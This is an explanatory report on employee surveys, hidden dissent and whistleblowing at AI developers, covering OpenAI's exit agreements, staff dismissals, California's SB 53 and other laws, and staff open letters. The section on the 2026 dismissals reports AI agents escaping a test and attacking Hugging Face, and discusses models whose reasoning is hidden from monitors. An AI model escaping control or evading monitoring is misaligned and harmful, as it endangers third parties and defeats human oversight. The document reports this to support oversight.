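Other evidence is less encouraging. Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, pooled 89 studies of health messages that told people how others behave or think one should behave. The average effect was a tenth of a standard deviation, and it disappeared once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish successful experiments. Few of the studies checked whether the messages changed people's beliefs about what others think, so the result is stronger evidence against norm messages in general than against correcting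 a mistaken belief that a survey has already found.

Voicing an opinion is the behaviour that matters most here. *What we think others think and do about climate change* (2025) measured people's willingness to speak up about climate change in several countries. Telling them the true level of public agreement was largely ineffective. It may have made them slightly more willing to express their own view, but the estimated effect was tiny and the interval around it included zero. *Attempts to correct pluralistic ignorance* (2026), a field study of meat-eating in supermarkets, likewise concluded that simple interventions may not be enough on their own.

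The results may be mixed because information helps only where speaking up is fairly safe. In the mathematical model in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (2026), accurate information works best in cultures with loose norms, while making it less risky to speak up is more effective in cultures with strict ones. If the same holds for companies, an employer whose staff have seen a critic lose her job should address their fear of speaking up before expecting much from sharing survey results.

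### When publication does harm

Dissenters may learn from a published count that few colleagues agree with them. If 4 of 100 engineers want to wait, and each had imagined 30 allies, publishing the count gives them a good reason to keep quiet and gives the director a figure to use against them. The four may still be right about the battery, so the company should publish their reasons next to the count and say that the vote doesn't settle whether the test failed.

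An organisation shouldn't publish only the survey results it likes. Once staff notice, they will assume the worst about every survey whose results it withholds. The simplest protection is to announce the publication date before anyone has seen the answers.

Publishing the results can also encourage the behaviour it was meant to discourage. Habit Weekly's *A guide to understanding nuances in social norms interventions* describes a boomerang effect, where telling people that something undesirable is common leads more of them to do it. Reporting that 70 per cent of staff have kept a safety concern to themselves could have that effect, because it makes silence sound normal. If the survey also found that 90 per cent want colleagues to raise such concerns, the company should lead with that figure and still report the other.

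Some managers will want to know who gave the bad answers. Suppose the results show five objectors in a team of 12, and the head of the team privately asks each member whether they were one of them. All 12 say no. The five objectors have had to falsify their views to their manager, and all 12 people have learned that an anonymous answer can lead to questioning. The company should issue a written rule against such questions before it releases any results. It can still invite people to discuss the findings, provided that nobody has to say how they answered.

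Stating an uncertain survey result too firmly can discredit a sound concern. Suppose 44 of 80 randomly chosen employees in a large company want to postpone the launch, and someone announces that most staff do. The 95% interval runs from about 44 to 66 per cent, so the claim may be false. If a second survey finds 47 per cent, opponents will say that the first was wrong, and people may stop listening to the concern about the battery, even though it never depended on a majority. The statement "roughly half of staff want to postpone" would have been consistent with both surveys.

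These risks call for careful publication, but they rarely justify keeping the whole result within management. The exception is an accusation against a named person, which should go to an investigator. Managers may need a few days to prepare a reply, but they should not be able to move the publication date.

### When nothing happens afterwards

Before a survey, an engineer can tell herself that management doesn't know about the problem. Once the company publishes the results, everyone knows that management knows. If management then does nothing, staff have better evidence than before that speaking up is useless.

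The interviews by Milliken and colleagues and the laboratory experiment on powerlessness suggest that people keep quiet when speaking seems useless. Neither study followed people after an employer had ignored their survey answers, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that they would be less candid in the next survey. Staff could skip that survey, tick whichever answers finish it fastest, or exaggerate in the hope that somebody will finally notice. Any of these would make the second survey's answers less reliable than the first's.

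A company may have a good reason to keep its launch date despite the survey results, and staff who hear the reason can argue with it. If they hear nothing, they can't tell whether anyone read their answers.

### What to do with a finding

The company should begin by stating what it found and how sure it is. It should then say what will change, what won't and why, and give a date for reporting back. In the company of 1,000 whose follow-up survey narrowed the worried share to between 37 and 60 per cent, the notice to staff might read:

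> Between 37 and 60 per cent of staff are worried about the safety of the launch. The range is wide because many people did not answer. Most comments were about the second battery test, which an outside laboratory will repeat within four weeks. We are keeping the launch date for now because we have no confirmed fault, but we will postpone if the battery fails again. A member of the board will report the result, whatever it is, to all staff on the last Friday of next month.

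Everyone who reads this can check whether the company kept its word, which they couldn't do with a promise to "strengthen our safety culture". If the laboratory is late, the board member should still report on the promised Friday and explain the delay.

The company should later repeat the questions with the same wording and the same protection for respondents. New wording or a switch from anonymous to confidential forms can change the answers even if nobody's views have changed. A small change in the results is also weak evidence that views have shifted. Suppose 40 of 100 randomly chosen staff are worried in the spring, and 32 of another 100 in the autumn. The fall is 8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 5.

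Even a real fall in the share of worried staff can happen because worried people resigned. If 400 of 1,000 staff are worried, 100 of those 400 resign, and only 20 of their 100 replacements are worried, the share drops from 40 to 32 per cent without anybody feeling safer. The company should check who left before treating the fall as an improvement.

An organisation can find out whether people have become more willing to speak by repeating the comparison between named and anonymous forms. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 engineers objected under their own names and 38 of another 100 did so anonymously. If the later figures are 32 and 38, staff are about as worried as before, but more of them are prepared to tell their manager.

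## What staff at AI developers risk, and the channels open to them

An engineer who objects to a launch date risks her manager's goodwill and perhaps a promotion. A researcher at an AI developer (one of the few companies that build the most capable general AI models) can lose far more. She may also have no legal protection if what worries her is dangerous but legal.

### What speaking up can cost

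AI developers pay researchers partly in shares, or in units that work like shares, which staff earn gradually. Suppose a company grants a researcher shares worth $2 million that vest over four years, with a quarter becoming hers each year. If it dismisses her after the first year, she loses $1.5 million, even if a rival hires her the next day. If the shares don't trade on a stock exchange, she may be able to sell the quarter she owns only when the company arranges a sale, which gives it some power over her even after she leaves.

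She has also promised to keep the company's secrets. To explain why a model worries her, she may need to describe how engineers built it or what it did in an unpublished test. An outsider can't judge her concern without such details, but a competitor could use them.

Few other employers do the same work as an AI developer, and they may hesitate to hire someone known for taking a dispute outside the company. Losing the job is even riskier for a researcher on an H-1B visa, because US rules generally give her at most 60 days after it ends to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave the country.

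Loyalty can keep people quiet too. A week after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company's mission had been central to their lives. A researcher may believe that her employer is more careful than its rivals, and that criticising it in public would help the rivals. But devotion to the mission can make people speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human ability.

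Ordinary whistleblower laws in the United States, such as section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, mostly protect people who report a crime, a fraud or a breach of regulation. There may be no rule against a new design that makes a model harder to monitor, so a researcher who warns about one may not be reporting a violation.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. The researcher in the example above would have risked her $500,000 of vested equity as well as the $1.5 million that had not yet vested. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Kokotajlo gave up his equity to stay free to criticise the company.

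The agreements also made former employees' statements an unreliable guide to opinion inside OpenAI. Those who said nothing critical might have left contented, or they might have signed away their right to complain and been barred from saying so. Staff had few other outlets. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give information to the investigators reviewing the board's attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

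Altman said he had not known about the threat to vested equity, that OpenAI had never carried it out, and that he was embarrassed by it. The company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from their promise not to criticise OpenAI. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, it had also set up a hotline for anonymous concerns by the following month.

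Members of Congress asked how far these changes went. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators noted that OpenAI's supplier code required suppliers to ban retaliation and provide channels for whistleblowers. They asked whether OpenAI followed the same rules, and who its own channels reported to. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote to Altman, citing warnings from insiders that had appeared in the New York Times that June.

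### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen people signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff and two were from Google DeepMind. Six of the 13 withheld their names. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they were concerned about were not yet regulated.

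They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It will support a culture of open criticism, provided that staff protect trade secrets.
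- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Most hotlines are not "verifiably" anonymous. A company can promise not to trace a caller, and a vendor can promise not to pass on her details, but she has to take their word for it. A ring signature, for example, would let her report without relying on those promises. The second principle also covers who receives the report, so a hotline that leads only to the company's own lawyers doesn't satisfy it, however well it hides the caller.

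The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because staff would decide for themselves when the other processes had failed, and nobody can take back a secret once it is public. The signatories partly met this objection by agreeing that people should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. In October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns.

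### Dismissals over alleged leaks

The exit agreements affected people who had decided to leave. OpenAI has also dismissed safety researchers for allegedly sharing information, and in the best-known cases it has not said publicly what they shared.

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. Both had worked on the team responsible for controlling AI systems more capable than people. Aschenbrenner says the company dismissed him on a pretext after he took worries about its security to the board. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, relates Aschenbrenner's account of the other complaints against him, including that he had told outsiders he expected advanced AI to become a government project. He says such conversations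 were normal at OpenAI.

The dispute of autumn 2026 stemmed from a break-in that July, when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records of the attack. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on written arguments that its models were safe.

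All three also worried about losing what researchers call monitorability. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of misbehaviour. A model that did more of its reasoning internally might be more capable, but harder to supervise. Balesni helped draft a proposal for companies to agree not to build such models, and says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

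On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, describes what followed. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of passing information about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, whom METR had brought in to help read the records of the attack. Some of the three had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

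OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams. In a longer statement, reported in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), it added that investigators had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter. OpenAI also told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

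| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The three researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They repeatedly broke clear rules on sensitive information | The stated reasons are a pretext, and nobody put them in writing |
| Contact with outside organisations | Many researchers work with such groups productively | Korbak says talking to METR was his job, and Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt |
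| Signal | The company had not approved it, but it was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice in the industry |
| An executive's email | The access itself was not the problem | Wang says she had asked for its removal, opened one sensitive email by accident and reported this within minutes |
| Safety concerns | They played no part | Korbak believes his warnings about monitorability were the reason |

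### What nobody has shown

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled or whom it harmed. The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source for The Information. Korbak and colleagues mention a rumour about a shared memo meant for the board, which they say nobody at OpenAI raised with them.

The evidence for retaliation is mostly the timing of the dismissals and the weakness of the reasons the researchers say they were given. All three had been outspoken, and OpenAI dismissed them within weeks of their most visible work. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the reasons were probably a pretext, because the three meetings were simultaneous and the explanations differed. A company that had traced a leak to three colleagues might also dismiss them at the same time,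 to stop them warning one another, but the different explanations are harder to explain. Wang says OpenAI told her it dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, yet a spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access.

Some facts favour OpenAI. According to the researchers' letter, 394 of its employees signed a public petition that summer asking for slower AI development, so signing was evidently not enough to get someone dismissed. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes a post in which Korbak, while still employed, said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. A company set on silencing him could have objected earlier. But a company might tolerate criticism on social media and still punish someone for giving outside investigators more help than it wanted.

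Comparing the three with other staff would be more informative than either side's statements. The security team also questioned other people. If OpenAI kept less outspoken colleagues who had used Signal in the same way with the same outsiders, its explanation would look weak. If it would have dismissed anyone who did what the three did, their opinions probably didn't affect the decision. An independent reviewer could check this in the investigation file without publishing any secrets.

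*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the researchers feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to limit METR's access. The company said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter and remained committed to outside assessors. thezvi points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it was sincere.

Whatever the reason, the dismissals may have changed what other staff are willing to say. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a stake in the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable, because nobody outside the investigation can tell what the three did wrong. Researchers who don't know what is forbidden will also avoid things that are allowed. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI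 for written rules on working with outside groups, which would help staff even if every dismissal was justified.

The case also weakens the advice to report from a personal device, because an employer can ask to see the device. Refusing may look like guilt, and apparently using self-deleting messages may too.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked it to promise not to dismiss people for sharing safety information. They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered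 that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he accuses it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law, and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that every major developer faces the same problem with its models. Bonta's claims concern how OpenAI tested its models rather than how it treated its staff, so a ruling may not settle why the three lost their jobs.

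### The companies' case for secrecy

A few pages describing a new model design can save a competitor months of work. A thief who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the developer's safeguards, so researchers who want strong safeguards have their own reason to want secrets kept.

Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), a Romanian summary of a Reuters investigation, describes the October arrest of an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors accuse him of planting an audio recorder in a conference room for executives and using an internal AI tool to look up their travel to Saudi Arabia. These allegations help explain why a company might investigate unexplained contacts with outsiders that autumn.

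Other developers set similar limits. When Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, it told its own staff to share information freely except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak. Researchers there know in advance that they can't share information about architectures, but the concern Korbak and Balesni had been raising was about that subject.

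Companies can also fairly argue that investigations need some privacy. If investigators announce what they are looking for, a leaker can delete the evidence, and publishing accusations against former employees could harm people who did nothing wrong. OpenAI said it generally keeps individual employment matters private. That is a good reason not to tell newspapers what the three did, but if their account is accurate, it doesn't explain why the company would not tell the three themselves in writing.

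Secrecy does not always conflict with speaking up, because a company that wants to protect its secrets needs to hear from employees who notice security weaknesses. According to Mediafax, five people told Reuters that staff concerns about lax security had reached OpenAI's executives and board. The concerns included research documents that too many employees could open and internal tools that nobody had checked properly. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects on separate systems with restricted access. Employees who notice such weaknesses may not come forward if they have seen colleagues dismissed without explanation.

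### What the companies publish about reporting

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index*. It looks at whether each company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good that policy is and how the company has treated people who spoke up. In the July 2025 edition, OpenAI was the only company to have published its full policy. The institute noted that OpenAI did so after the reports about its exit agreements.

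| Developer | Public document | Anonymous route | Who receives a report | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Policy on raising concerns (2024) | Yes, a hotline | The company | Suspected breaches of law or company policy |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024 version) | Yes | The officer in charge of the policy, or board members if the report is about that officer | Possible breaches of the safety policy itself |
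| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Yes, a helpline | Google's compliance staff | Breaches of the code, company policy or law |
| Meta | Its code of conduct | Yes | Meta's compliance staff | Breaches of the code, company policy or law |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Not described | Government agencies | Imminent threats to public safety |

The first four companies say they forbid retaliation. xAI says in its framework that staff have whistleblower protections if they report such a threat to a government agency, but it describes no internal procedure there. Anthropic also promised in the 2024 version of its policy that no agreement with staff would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly or disclosing that the agreement existed. That promise addresses both problems Vox found at OpenAI.

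Anthropic's channel is better suited to AI safety concerns than a general ethics line, because its recipient is responsible for AI safety. But staff can't report a danger as a breach of the safety policy if the policy permits it. At Google and Meta, a researcher worried about an experimental model would use a system that also handles complaints about expenses and harassment, and the person who opens her report may not understand it.

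None of the five is known to publish how many safety reports its staff make, how many are anonymous or what happens to them. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether employees trust the channels or avoid them.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, made some of this compulsory. Its employee rules apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rules protect only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They don't cover contractors, or an engineer who maintains the payment system, even if she sees an alarming test result.

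A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk.
- The company has broken the transparency rules in the same law, for instance by failing to follow its published safety framework.

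A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. A researcher who has watched agents break out of a test may well qualify, but one who thinks the industry is moving too fast probably doesn't, because her worry is not specific enough.

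SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. The developer must send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and must share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those accused in the report. This partly meets the second principle of the Right to Warn letter, but SB 53 doesn't require that staff be able to verify their anonymity or that the internal channel lead to an independent body.

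The three researchers' case shows the limits of SB 53's protection. Their work on safety probably made them covered employees, and a warning to a manager about monitorability could count as a protected report if it described a sufficiently specific danger. The law does not protect disclosures to METR or Redwood, because they are private organisations. If the researchers sued and showed that a protected report had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons, and to do so it would have to produce in court the kind of detail it has so far kept private.

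Laws elsewhere draw the line in different places.

| Law | Who is protected | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Yes, if the danger to public health or safety is substantial and specific |
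| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers, including many agency staff | Yes, if it is likely to endanger someone's health or safety |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Not directly |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |

The British law matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. It can protect a researcher there who warns her employer about a danger that no statute forbids, but it sets much stricter conditions for disclosures to the press.

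The European directive covers breaches of listed EU laws. Since 2 August 2026 the list has included the AI Act, which obliges providers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. A company that ignores a serious danger may therefore be breaking the law before anyone is hurt. The directive also protects people who go public, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

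The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions through an encrypted mailbox. A researcher in San Francisco could use it too, but European law against retaliation may not protect her from a Californian employer.

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to fill this gap nationwide, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but it had not become law by December 2026. It would protect staff who tell the government or their employer about a danger to public safety, public health or national security. A dismissed employee could complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department took too long, go to a federal court, which could order reinstatement and double back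 pay. Employees could not give up these rights by signing a contract.

A federal law could also take protection away. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in 2026. According to Wiblin, it would override much of the AI law in California, Illinois and New York by stopping states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part. If such a bill voided California's rules on safety plans, there would be no breaches of those rules for employees to report. Whether they could still report a catastrophic danger would depend on the bill's wording.

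### Help from outside the company

An employee who is unsure whether a concern is serious can ask for advice before reporting it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, runs a service that lets them ask independent experts questions anonymously. It also campaigns for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. Psst, another non-profit, offers an encrypted store where workers can leave an account of what they have seen. Its lawyers look for matching accounts, so it works much like an information escrow.

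These groups have their own views on regulation. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), the initiative's Karl Koch, Psst's Amber Scorah and the AI researcher Alex Turner present the dismissals at OpenAI as evidence that companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves. An employee may share that view, but she should still get advice from a lawyer who acts only for her. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, she can reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That condition again excludes dangers that are legal.

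Outside assessors who work within the company are a newer possible channel. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can talk to the researchers responsible for the work they are assessing, so an employee can raise a concern with an expert as part of her job. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then learn that staff had told the assessors something OpenAI would not confirm, but not what it was.

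## What is known about hidden views inside AI developers

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI developers signed a public letter about the speed of their industry, and about a quarter of them withheld their names. Outsiders can compare how often signatories at different companies did this. It is harder to tell why they did, or what the thousands of colleagues who did not sign think.

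### What the signatories agreed to

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) makes a mild request. Its signatories warn that AI companies believe they are close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling that pace, but they don't ask anyone to slow down now.

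thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, argues that this wording let people sign without sharing a particular view of the dangers. It avoids words such as "pause" and doesn't spell out how bad the worst outcomes could be. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, which reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, also found that the signatories disagreed among themselves.

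Their comments on the letter's website show how much their views differ. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately slowing AI could do more harm than good, but he wanted anyone who tried it to have planned it first.

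All three signed by name. People could only sign the letter or not, so the list groups together people with very different private preferences, as the manager's yes-or-no question did in the launch meeting. The total therefore doesn't show how many staff want AI development to slow down.

### Who withheld their names

The figures below come from a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on 28 July, the day the letter came out (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

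| Employer | Signatories | Unnamed | Share unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| All | 1,134 | 267 | 24% |

Signatories at Google were about twice as likely to withhold their names as those at OpenAI. A gap that wide would almost never arise by chance if both groups had been equally inclined to do so.

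Support from management might explain this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter. Google gave only a general statement about developing AI safely, quoted in Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. But Meta declined to comment, according to Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), and its signatories were as willing to give their names as OpenAI's. Perhaps the more nervous staff at Meta did not sign even anonymously. The unnamed share covers only people who signed, so it could be low even at a company where everyone is frightened.

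At Anthropic, 128 employees signed without giving their names, although they had little reason to expect punishment for agreeing with their chief executive. An unnamed signature doesn't show whom the signer wanted to hide from. They may have wanted to avoid journalists or online abuse from strangers. Some may have worried about a future employer, or about the US government if they were in the country on a visa.

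An unnamed signature is in one respect better evidence of a sincere view than a named one. When the chief executive and several founders have put their names at the top of a list, an employee may add hers to please them or to fit in with her team. She has no such reason to sign unnamed, because they can't see that she signed. So some of the 405 named signatures from Anthropic could be preference falsification, while the 128 unnamed ones probably are not.

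Unnamed signatures can be faked. If nobody checks that "Anonymous, Google" works at Google, an outsider could sign that way any number of times, but whoever does check will probably learn the signer's identity.

If names had been compulsory, at least 867 people would still have signed. Some of the 267 who withheld their names would probably have given them if that had been the only way to sign, so the option to withhold a name raised the total by at most 31 per cent. The organisers could have measured the effect properly by offering the option to a random half of the staff they approached.

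Only five of the 267 unnamed signatories (about 2 per cent) left a public comment, compared with 65 of the 867 who gave their names (7.5 per cent). One of the five unnamed commenters, at Anthropic, was terrified by how unprepared society is. Another, at Meta, thought people had exaggerated the most advanced models' security capabilities, but still worried about attacks on hospitals. None of the five comments is stronger than the one Edwards-Appell signed. The comments give no sign that the unnamed signatories were hiding more extreme views, though five are too few to show what the other 262 thought.

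Six of the 13 signatories (46 per cent) of the Right to Warn letter of June 2024 withheld their names, as The Hill also reported, a much higher share than in the later letter. The earlier signatories were accusing their employers of silencing people, while the later ones were asking the government for something that two of the largest employers supported, so the fall doesn't show that AI developers' staff became less afraid. With only 13 signatories, one person's change of mind would also have moved the earlier share by eight percentage points.

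### How many colleagues agreed

The list kept growing after it appeared. Willison gives a later total of 1,324, up 190 from 28 July. The number at OpenAI rose from 330 to 394 by the time the three dismissed researchers wrote their own letter. Some later signatories may have had higher thresholds and waited to see who else had signed. Others may have first heard about the letter in the news.

Several signatories wanted to show colleagues that they were not alone. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter helps establish common knowledge that the industry may need ways to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once staff at every company, in China as well as the United States, could see that the others wanted to slow down too. The letter could show staff that others supported its modest request,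 but not that they held stronger views, since a reader can't tell which of the named signatories share Klingner's wish to slow down and which agree with Sawyer.

None of these totals shows what share of staff support the letter. If a company employs 5,000 people and 500 sign, at least some of those 500 support it. The other 4,500 may disagree, be too busy, fear the consequences, dislike petitions or never have seen the letter. Someone who wants AI development to stop might also refuse to sign it because it is too mild.

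### The claim that 82 per cent stay silent

In October 2026 the technology news site Tech.co reported on a survey of AI workers by Movchan Agency, a communications firm. According to the article, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), 82 per cent of respondents had stayed silent about safety concerns in internal meetings, and 54 per cent had done so more than once.

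The headline is narrower than what the 82 per cent reported, which was keeping quiet about "a safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because speaking felt professionally risky. That would include an engineer who said nothing about an inflated accuracy figure in a sales presentation, or one who kept quiet when she thought a product was less capable than her boss claimed. The survey can't show how many of the 82 per cent had a concern about safety.

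The survey's wording also includes feeling at risk as a reason for the silence. This excludes people who kept quiet only because they thought nobody would listen, so the survey can't compare how often fear and futility kept people silent. Of those asked why they had stayed silent, 42 per cent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent mentioned fear of losing equity.

Even without these problems, a figure of 82 per cent would not make AI companies unusual. Milliken and colleagues interviewed employees from ordinary industries, and 85 per cent of them had kept quiet about an important issue at least once.

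"AI workers" is also a loose description, which could cover both a researcher who trains the largest models and a programmer who adds a chatbot to a shop's website. Before citing the figure, a reader would need to know how many people answered, where the agency found them and how it checked their jobs. With 100 respondents chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 74% to 90%, which is precise enough for most purposes. But if the agency recruited people who had clicked on a post about AI safety, even 10,000 respondents would not make the sample representative. A communications agency also benefits when journalists repeat a striking number.

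The result is consistent with people who work on AI sometimes holding back their views, as employees elsewhere do, but it doesn't support the claim that four in five staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are hiding safety concerns.

### Surveys that protect the respondent

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) gave far more attention to privacy in designing a survey of people who work in AI. The survey runs on LimeSurvey, does not track IP addresses, and stores any contact details separately from the answers. Every question is optional, including where the respondent works. An ethics board at Coventry University approved the survey.

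These precautions make it safer to answer but limit what the results can show. If many people leave out their employer, nobody can compare OpenAI with Google. If nobody checks who is answering, a student or a competitor's employee can take part. People who visit a whistleblowing group's website are also more likely than their colleagues to have something to report. The survey could still reveal kinds of concern that managers have never heard of, since that takes only one detailed answer, but it would be a poor way to estimate how many staff share them.

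Private interviews with unnamed staff have similar limits. In March 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI published a report that the US State Department had commissioned. Its researchers had spoken to more than 200 people, including employees of the leading AI developers, some of whom described safety worries they had not voiced in public. The researchers also asked people at AI developers to estimate the chance of an AI incident with global and irreversible effects during 2024. The estimates ranged from 4 to 20 per cent, but the researchers warned that they were informal and probably biased.

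The year passed without such an incident, but that is only weak evidence against an estimate of 20 per cent and even weaker evidence against one of 4 per cent. Readers could not check who had given which figure or whether more relaxed colleagues had declined to talk. The interviews show that some staff were privately alarmed two years before the letter of July 2026, but AI systems and the companies have changed so much since then that the interviews are a poor guide to what staff think now.

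### Why staff spoke out in September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, and giving up that money makes it more likely that he meant what he wrote.

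SmarterArticles also reports that days later, a senior safety researcher and former colleague of Coxon publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Staff who spoke publicly that month included Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, Julie Steele at OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch at Google.

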